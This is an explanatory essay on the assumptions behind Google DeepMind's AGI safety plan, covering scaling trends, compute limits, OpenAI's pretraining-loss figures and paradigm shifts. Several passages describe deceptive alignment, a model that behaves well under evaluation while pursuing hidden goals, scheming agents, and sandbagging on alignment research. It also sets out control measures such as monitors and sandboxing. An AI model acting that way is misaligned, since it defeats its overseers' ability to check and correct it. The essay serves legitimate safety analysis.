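# The assumptions behind technical AGI safety plans: continued scaling, no ceiling at human level, uncertain timelines and gradual progress

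## What does an AGI safety plan assume, and why does it need to?

Google (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Several companies are trying to build it, and some publish plans for doing so without causing a catastrophe. Such a plan sets out which dangers the developer expects, which training methods and safeguards should contain them, and how to check that the safeguards work. It also rests on assumptions about how people will build AGI, how capable it can become, and when and how suddenly it will arrive.

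Planners often leave those beliefs unstated. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions, with the evidence for each and the design choices that depend on it. Samuel Albanie, the co-author who did much of the work on that part, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the assumptions had been implicit in the laboratory's research. Writing them out made the team ask what the evidence was and, more importantly in Albanie's view, "Under which circumstances do we need to throw some of this stuff away".

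### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has picked up a lot of general information but still has to be shaped for use.

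Post-training shapes the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning. The training process rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever was rewarded. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and turn models into agents that carry out tasks over many steps by connecting them to tools such as web browsers.

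Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the grader rewards. If the grader can't tell a good output from one that only looks good, training will favour outputs that look good, whether or not they are. Much of the Google DeepMind plan is meant to address this problem.

### What the plan is supposed to prevent

Shah and colleagues plan for a level they call Exceptional AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including tasks like learning a new skill. The level comes from a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, where it is called "Virtuoso AGI". Filan objected that it is easy to beat 99% of people at most things, since anyone who learns ten words of a rare language knows it better than 99% of people do. Albanie replied that the comparison covers only people who have the skill in question,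 so a test of English writing would compare the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This sets the threshold close to the top of each field. The level is only an illustration, because different harms require different capabilities and won't all become possible at the same level.

The plan concerns severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The permanent destruction of humanity would qualify, but a self-driving car crash would not, since human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. They want society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide where the threshold lies between these two cases.

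Technical AGI safety plans focus mostly on two routes to severe harm, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" here covers anything the system could in principle predict from its own workings or its training, including a bias it could never put into words. But a tasteless joke about death, told to a user at a funeral, doesn't count as misalignment if nobody told the model about the funeral.

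Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Such a system could behave well whenever it was being evaluated, so good test results would be weak evidence that it was safe. This is one reason the plan can't consist of testing alone.

Shah and colleagues put two other kinds of harm out of scope. One is harm from honest mistakes, as when an agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They think ordinary safety engineering handles these fairly well. The other is structural risk, where harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems and no single one is at fault. Reducing these risks often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create by itself.

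### The evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues favour an "observe and mitigate" policy for most risks from a new technology, which means releasing it in stages and fixing problems as they appear. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

The observe and mitigate approach fails when the first observation would be a disaster. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because they couldn't safely test it. Severe harms from AI also call for precaution. But someone who designs a precaution before the dangerous capability exists has little evidence to work from, and may spend years on a defence that turns out to be unworkable, excessive or unnecessary. Governments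 face this evidence dilemma too. Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Shah and colleagues look for a middle course between the two. For any given risk, a developer can either work on defences now or wait for more evidence about the capability behind it. Deferring has advantages, since a defence is much easier to design once the developer knows how the capability arises, and some worries will turn out to be unfounded. But deferring is safe only if the evidence arrives before the harm does, so a developer who defers a risk is making an assumption about how AI will develop.

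The choice of what to work on now also depends on how much time there is and what the AI will be like. Some lines of safety research might give robust theoretical guarantees but could take many years, while others are rough and empirical but would be ready sooner. A method for improving the training signal is of no use for a system that doesn't learn from one. Shah and colleagues conclude that nobody can develop an effective strategy without at least a basic model of how people will build AI.

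### The five assumptions

Their model consists of five statements:

1. **Current paradigm continuation.** For the foreseeable future, developers will go on building frontier AI by scaling up computation and data, by using learning and search to turn these into capability, and by finding algorithms that use both more efficiently.
2. **No human ceiling.** AI capability will not stop advancing when it reaches the level of the most capable humans.
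3. **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it is plausible that Exceptional AGI will exist by 2030.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement.** AI that automates research could plausibly start a feedback loop, in which AI research produces better AI, which does more research.
5. **Approximate continuity.** General capability will not make large jumps while the inputs to it (computation, data and research effort) rise gradually, although it may still rise very fast in calendar time.

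The third and fourth assumptions are mostly claims that something *could* happen. If it doesn't, a developer who prepared for it has wasted some effort and perhaps neglected some slower, deeper research. The first and fifth are predictions that the plan depends on. If a developer counts on gradual progress and capabilities jump suddenly, the safeguards in place may have been built for a much weaker system. The assumption about the human ceiling falls between these two kinds, because Shah and colleagues state it flatly in the body of the paper, while their summary treats capability beyond the human level as "a serious possibility to prepare for".

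The table shows how each assumption leads to a decision about the plan.

| Assumption | What follows if it is true | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Future systems will still learn from a signal that separates good actions from bad ones. An accurate signal will be costly, and it will cover only the situations that come up in training. | Amplified oversight to supply the signal; robust training to widen the range of situations; monitoring that saves the costly checks for suspicious cases |
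| No human ceiling | People alone cannot supervise the most capable systems. | Amplified oversight; a growing share of safety work for AI systems |
| Uncertain timelines | Developers may need safeguards at short notice. | An "anytime" approach: measures that fit into today's way of training and running models |
| Potential for accelerating improvement | People may have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and react. | AI assistance to speed up safety research as well |
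| Approximate continuity | Developers can extrapolate from current systems and test each safeguard as capability grows. | Preparation for the next several steps in scale; more powerful capabilities left for later |

The last row matters for misuse as much as for misalignment. Shah and colleagues want developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities, forecast when a model will cross a set threshold, and have security and access restrictions ready by then. If a model went from far below the threshold to far above it in one step, the forecast would not help them prepare.

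### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight, which appears twice in the table, is the plan's main answer to the grading problem. A person judging moves by AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, would have no way to tell whether a strange move was a blunder or brilliant. Rewarding the program based on that person's opinion would teach it to play moves that people like.

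Amplified oversight aims to grade an AI's output as well as a human overseer would if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. People can't do this unaided, so they use AI systems to help uncover those reasons. In one version, training rewards two copies of a model for pointing out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. Suppose the first copy writes a program with a subtle security hole that the judge would miss. The second copy is rewarded for finding and explaining the hole, so the judge only has to follow the explanation and mark the first copy down. More generally, the method reduces a question that is too hard for people to judge to smaller questions that they may be able to judge.

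Shah and colleagues describe this last step as a hypothesis. People can be systematically biased even about simple questions, and the developer would then have to model and correct for the bias. There are also serious theoretical difficulties in the worst case. Shah and colleagues expect the overseer to have enough advantages to handle a moderately more capable system, even if the method would fail with a superintelligent one. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, reports some encouraging evidence that critiques written by AI help people notice flaws, but concedes that the larger hope of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

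A model that gets good grades in training may still behave badly in situations that training never covered, so robust training means searching for inputs that make it fail and adding them to the training. Grading everything a deployed model does would take too many resources, so a monitor that needs fewer resources reads all of it and passes the doubtful cases to a better one. In case the model is misaligned despite these measures, Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence borrowed from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access to tools, logging its actions, and running it in a sandbox.

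### What the plan covers and what it defers

The approach covers chatbots, reasoning models, agents, and systems whose concepts or abilities go somewhat beyond human understanding. It also covers AI that speeds up AI research by doing the kind of work human researchers do. It leaves three possibilities for later.

Goal drift is one risk that Shah and colleagues defer. A model that learned a great deal while running might revise the concepts in which its goals are framed, which might shift those goals and undo whatever safety the training had achieved. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that this kind of learning was far too weak to cause such a shift, and they want developers to keep measuring it. They do cover models that learn the wrong goal during training and only show it in new circumstances. They also defer the risk from AI that edits its own weights, which they don't expect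 in the foreseeable future.

The largest problem the plan defers is superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. It would bring capabilities that nobody can list yet, so Shah and colleagues don't try to design defences against them. They expect human researchers to be obsolete by that point and hope to rely on bootstrapping, where AI systems that people have already aligned align their successors. Only the first line of defence, alignment, makes this possible. An aligned model will try its best to align the next one. Tight security may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but the model could still do the research badly on purpose, and novel research is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes such a plan as a chain: Agent 0 helps provide the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (secretly working towards goals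 of its own), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to an arbitrarily powerful system. The first agent must not be scheming, because later agents cannot make up for it if it is.

Shah and colleagues also leave out governance, although they call it at least as important as the technical work. It matters because if one company blocks dangerous requests, an attacker will go to a competitor that doesn't.

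Google DeepMind's paper describes its plan as a "research agenda", with many problems still open. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists it as the company's public alignment agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of an outside review of AI companies, records no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind that explains how it will ensure control or alignment of AGI. That wording is harsh, but it doesn't contradict anything in the paper.

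### Similar premises in other plans

Google DeepMind lists its premises unusually carefully, but other developers' safety plans rest on premises too. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, starts from the premise that more computation will probably keep producing more capable AI, perhaps beyond human level within a decade, and that using AI in AI research could make the change especially fast. Anthropic was less sure how hard safety would be, so it chose a portfolio of research to suit anything from an easy problem to a nearly impossible one.

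OpenAI's safety plan relies mainly on the assumption that progress is continuous. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, disputes this history. He said the company had already released its 2019 model GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the plan strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

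People who want to stop AGI can depend on the same premises as people building it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the case for a treaty against superintelligence as a structured argument. An early step in that argument is that capability grows with computation and data, with no barrier in the way.

Other plans also make assumptions about who will be in charge. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a scenario in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to give up several months of progress for safety. Even in that scenario, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

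## Will scaling up AI training stop producing better AI?

Google DeepMind's plan assumes that developers will keep building frontier AI by scaling up. The usual objection is that scaling will soon stop producing better AI, and in early 2025 some people thought it already had. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that the major companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

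Shah and colleagues make three claims against this objection:

1. Growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove the past gains in capability.
2. These inputs can keep growing until about 2030.
3. Further growth will keep paying off.

It is hard to dispute that scaling up training has produced better AI so far. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, attributes a significant part of past improvement to computation. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with about twofold a year for mobile phone adoption at its fastest. We can largely judge whether the inputs can keep growing by counting power stations and chip factories. The claim that this growth will keep producing better AI is the weakest, because it extends a pattern beyond the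 range in which anyone has observed it.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. They train a series of small models with different amounts of computation, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve through the results. A developer can then estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. A simple version of the curve is:

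L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. That loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right word, 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. L is the average loss over a large body of text, and is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

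C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because even a perfect model couldn't predict some text, such as a stranger's phone number. The constant a scales the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent b determines how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

Because b is small, the returns diminish quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.1 and the avoidable loss, L − L0, starts at 1. Ten times the computation multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.1), reducing it to about 0.79. Another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.63, and a third to 0.50, so halving the avoidable loss takes about a thousand times the computation. Each equal reduction also takes a larger multiple of computation than the last. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 2.9 times the computation, going from 0.9 to 0.8 takes a further 3.2 times,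 and going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes a further 3.8 times.

Better algorithms help in the same way as more computation. A training method that reaches the same loss with half the operations is equivalent to doubling C.

In this formula, loss keeps falling towards L0 as computation multiplies, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Scaling could still stop working in practice, either because computation stops multiplying or because lower loss stops bringing useful new abilities. The formula can't rule out the second possibility because it only covers loss.

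### How much further the inputs can grow

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took around 2×10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2×10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many, would likely be feasible by 2030. The increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text, to GPT-4 was about as large. Epoch AI reached its 2030 estimate by calculating the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow.

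| Bottleneck | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's computation |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, spread over many sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency (delays inside the training run) | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts in total. An on-trend run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger but would need only about 200 times the power, because chips will be more efficient, calculate with less precise numbers, and run for longer. That is still 6 gigawatts, about six times what a large aluminium smelter uses. It is also more than the combined capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at the time of a later Epoch AI study, *Power Demands of Frontier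 AI Training*, which put that capacity at about 5 gigawatts and attributed only about a third of the data centres' demand to training.

Construction has been quick, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to the old fourfold trend.

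In 2024, chip production was limited by advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) and the supply of fast memory. Epoch AI thought manufacturers could expand enough by 2030 to supply training with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, twice as much as in the quarter before. But running models for users takes the same chips as training, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

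Data is the most uncertain of the four. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected this to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable supply, and text written by AI could add much more. At the low end of the estimate, data would run out before training reached 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4. *Slowdown After 2028*, a sceptical analysis of the same trends, predicts that human-written text will run out towards the end of the decade. A shortage of data hasn't stopped progress in pretraining so far, as OpenAI's figures below show.

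Latency is the least pressing constraint on scaling. A model's layers have to run one after another, so every training step takes a minimum amount of time. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model less and less. Latency therefore limits how large a training run developers can finish in a given time. Even the low estimate of that limit is 15 times the size of the run Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030, so developers are unlikely to reach it this decade.

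### Fourfold growth or two-and-a-half-fold

How soon anyone reaches 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute depends heavily on the growth rate. Counting from GPT-4's release, fourfold growth a year takes log(10,000)/log(4), or about 6.6 years, to get there, which is late 2029. At 2.5-fold growth a year it takes about 10 years, which is 2033.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. The largest training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because a developer can take a larger share of that supply. Developers have some room to do this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025.

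But training runs can't outgrow the chip supply for very long. If runs grow fourfold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply has to grow 1.6-fold a year, or more than tenfold in five years. Unless growth in chip production speeds up again, growth in training runs will eventually have to slow to roughly the same rate.

Money may run short before any physical input does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI puts the growth at fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion in three years, far more than any company's yearly revenue. Its spending will have to grow more slowly well before 2030, although cheaper chips and better algorithms will partly compensate for the slower growth.

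Growth also depends on investor confidence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found it feasible for all the main trends to continue to 2030, and listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why they might not. In November 2026, Reuters reported that technology shares had fallen sharply amid worries about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would earn a return. A fall in share prices makes new data centres harder to finance, though it doesn't cancel those already under construction. It therefore seems technically feasible for inputs to grow until 2030, but less certain that companies can finance that growth.

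### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence on whether pretraining was still working at the leading companies. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the company's measurements going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to watch. The table gives the values and labels from OpenAI's chart, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reproduced them in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026). Lower values are better.

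| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
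| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | |

OpenAI measured all of these on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Raising e to the power of a value gives the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the model as unsure, on average, as it is about the next piece of code. This number is 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That seemingly small difference separates a fluent chatbot from a system that solves famous open problems. The Millennium Prize problem is presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.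 OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved this problem with an internal model and about 10,000 agents.

People who thought in early 2025 that scaling had hit a wall were responding to a real slowdown. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by only 0.025 in the two years and nine months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. (GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better, but the models that followed went back to the old level.) The loss then fell by 0.127, about five times as much, in eleven months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before.

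So the flat stretch was not a limit of the method. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this explanation as the default hypothesis, not established fact. It fits Pachocki's account, in which most of the 2026 gain came from long-term investment in research and computation. Loss is also falling at Anthropic, whose curve Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

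The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having had little held-out data to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, around the time of GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. More specifically, Ord objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance, because it studied models with downloadable weights and found that their losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly.

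As Raschka points out, the chart's horizontal axis shows dates, but a test of the scaling law would need the amount of training computation. This is the gap that matters most for Shah and colleagues' argument. OpenAI's figures show that pretraining kept improving through 2026, but not how much extra computation each improvement took, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the returns matched the old scaling laws, beat them or fell short. L0 is also unknown, so nobody can tell from these values how much avoidable loss is left.

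It is also hard to predict which capabilities a lower loss will bring, even though growth in the inputs has kept lowering it. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of efforts to build AGI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. When OpenAI tried its models on unsolved mathematical problems, a series of breakthroughs began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects still more transformative capabilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be.

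### What sceptics can still argue

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Google DeepMind's plan includes new algorithms as well as larger training runs in the current paradigm, so a researcher could agree with the majority and still expect the paradigm to continue. The survey predates the results of 2026.

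A better argument is that reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, needs far more computation for each further gain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training recipe that sustains "long, log-linear performance improvement". Log-linear means that multiplying the computation by a given factor always adds the same amount of performance. If ten times the computation lifts a test score from 40 to 50, reaching 60 takes a hundred times the original computation, and reaching 70 takes a thousand times.

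Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that the charts companies use to present such results are easy to misread. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it plotted scores on a mathematics competition against computation, on an axis where each step to the right multiplies the computation. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, but the computation needed for each additional point scored grows exponentially.

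Developers can afford to keep multiplying the compute used for reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the training budget. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. Further gains then require more chips, power and money, as they do in pretraining.

*Slowdown After 2028* combines these worries into a scenario. In it, training computation grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than before, natural text runs out, and reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had. If AI hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds by then, repeating the amount of scaling seen in the six or so years after ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years.

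The part about reasoning training matters less than it did, because base models have started to improve quickly again, which gives that training more capability to bring out. The part about computation still holds. It doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who claim only that inputs can grow until about 2030, but a plan meant to last into the 2030s would need a new argument.

### If a wall appears after all

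Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail gracefully if scaling stops producing better AI, because slower progress would bring less danger. It would also give society more time to deal with the AI systems it already had.

This is right for risks that depend on future capabilities. An AI that can't outwit its overseers today won't become able to if progress stops, and slower approaches to safety research would have time to mature. The argument is much weaker for misuse, because existing models would still be available after a plateau. The remaining misuse risk depends heavily on where the plateau begins. When the paper came out at the start of April 2025, the newest model on OpenAI's chart was GPT-4.5. If a plateau began in December 2026, attackers could go on indefinitely using models well past the level that the chart labels "cybersecurity expert".

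Those models would also keep improving. OpenAI's history is a good test, since its pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 share a single point on the chart, with a loss of 0.904, although o1 was far better at math.

Ivanov tried to measure this effect across the industry. He scored 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's loss. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress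 (the plausible range is 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining.

On these figures, a complete stop in pretraining would halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the most capable closed models, or whether it would last if post-training were the only way to improve. It probably wouldn't last indefinitely, because reinforcement learning becomes so expensive. Progress would slow more if pretraining plateaued for lack of money than for lack of text, since post-training needs money too.

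Existing capability also becomes cheaper and more plentiful. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) documented the fall in the price of running models, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to 2026. An attacker who can afford one agent this year may be able to afford several next year, even if the model doesn't improve. Shah and colleagues similarly note, in another context, that AI with only human abilities could achieve things people can't if it ran at much larger scale and speed. Competitors would also catch up with a leader whose progress had stalled. Some of them release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

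A plateau would therefore leave Google DeepMind's work on preventing misuse (security, access restrictions, monitoring) about as necessary as before, and developers would have to retest old models for dangerous capabilities whenever someone found a better way to train or run them. Developers would also have trouble telling a lasting plateau from a temporary pause. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's loss had hardly moved in almost three years. A developer that took this for a permanent limit and wound down its preparations for stronger models would have been proved wrong within a few months.

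## What if advanced AI is built in a different way?

Even if scaling keeps working, developers may abandon the current paradigm for a method that works better. Shah and colleagues consider this a more serious problem for their plan than a stall in progress, because AI would keep getting more capable while safeguards designed for the old systems might not work on the new ones.

### Why the current paradigm might keep its lead

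Shah and colleagues first argue that the current paradigm has a head start. AI companies have built data centres and ordered chips because they expect present methods to keep working, and these commitments are costly to change. The cost of training a frontier system rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. People have also specialised. In 2023, the teaching platform Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in its AI courses. A new paradigm would have to compete without much of this equipment and expertise.

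Investors also have little reason to fund other approaches while scaling pays off. Research into an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to produce results, and its success may make the assets they have already bought less valuable. Shah and colleagues know of no other approach, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing with scaling.

They concede that if frontier AI needs exponentially more computation, it also needs more and more capital, which makes a cheaper route to the same capability attractive. They still expect the vast majority of research money to stay with the current paradigm, and so far it has. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun set up to pursue an alternative, has $1.03 billion, making it "one of the best-capitalized contrarian bets" in AI according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Anthropic spent about that much on computation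 and infrastructure every ten days in the third quarter of 2026.

These arguments are strongest against an approach that has little in common with present AI. A new learning algorithm could probably run on the same chips, and the same engineers could build it, so the leading companies could switch without abandoning all their existing investments. The argument about incentives also holds only while scaling works. If it stopped working, those companies would still have large research teams and enormous data centres, and they would have a strong reason to look for a new method. That would make a paradigm shift more likely, so it is less certain that the plan would fail gracefully if scaling stopped working.

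The lack of a mature rival is good evidence about the next few years but not the next twenty. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a new paradigm, argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that 10 or 20 years is plenty of time for people to invent, refine and scale up a technique that doesn't exist yet. Shah and colleagues accept that their argument isn't decisive, because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts.

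### How much the assumption rules out

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. Albanie told Filan that AI could stop using transformers, the network design behind today's large language models, without violating the assumption. Albanie sees transformers as a natural continuation of convolutional networks, an older design with built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions and learn more from the data, and a further step in that direction would still count as the same paradigm. Albanie would even include evolutionary search, which repeatedly generates many variants of a system and keeps the best ones.

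Brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into software, would break the assumption. So would systems that don't get their abilities from learning, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand. Albanie found it hard to name an example closer to current AI.

Filan proposed an agent that reasons strictly by probability theory and improves with more computation. Albanie first said that this would mean revisiting large parts of the plan, because amplified oversight assumes a certain way of training. Filan replied that such an agent could be uncertain about what it should be rewarded for and treat the overseers' judgements as evidence. Albanie agreed that this would fit.

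As Filan pointed out, a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. Albanie called this one of the plan's looser assumptions. It is therefore likely to hold, but it doesn't justify much research. If future AI learns, it will need a training signal, which is enough to justify work on amplified oversight. It doesn't follow that future AI will learn from human text, that it will stop learning when the developer releases it, or that people will be able to read its reasoning. Several safety methods depend on at least one of these.

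Shah and colleagues rely on a narrower premise when they put off dealing with goal drift. They do so partly because current network designs sacrifice much of the capacity for long sequential reasoning so that developers can train them in parallel. A successor to the transformer that removed this limit would fall inside the paradigm, but it would make goal drift a concern sooner.

A rough calculation shows why the breadth of the definition matters. Filan suggested estimating how long the paradigm will last with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for cases where we have a track record and nothing else. If something has lasted n years, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will last another year. To get the chance that it lasts five more years, we multiply five such fractions:

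(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + 5)/(n + 6) = (n + 1)/(n + 6)

The table applies this formula at the end of 2026 to three features of current AI, from the broadest to the narrowest.

| Feature | Approximate start | Chance of lasting five more years | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning as the leading method | 2012 | 75% | Shaping behaviour with a training signal |
| Transformers | 2017 | 67% | Part of the case for deferring goal drift |
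| Models trained to reason in words | 2024 | 38% | Monitors that read the reasoning |

The percentages are only illustrative, because we know much more about these features than how old they are. But readable reasoning, which is very convenient for an overseer, has by far the shortest track record of the three.

### Brain-like AGI

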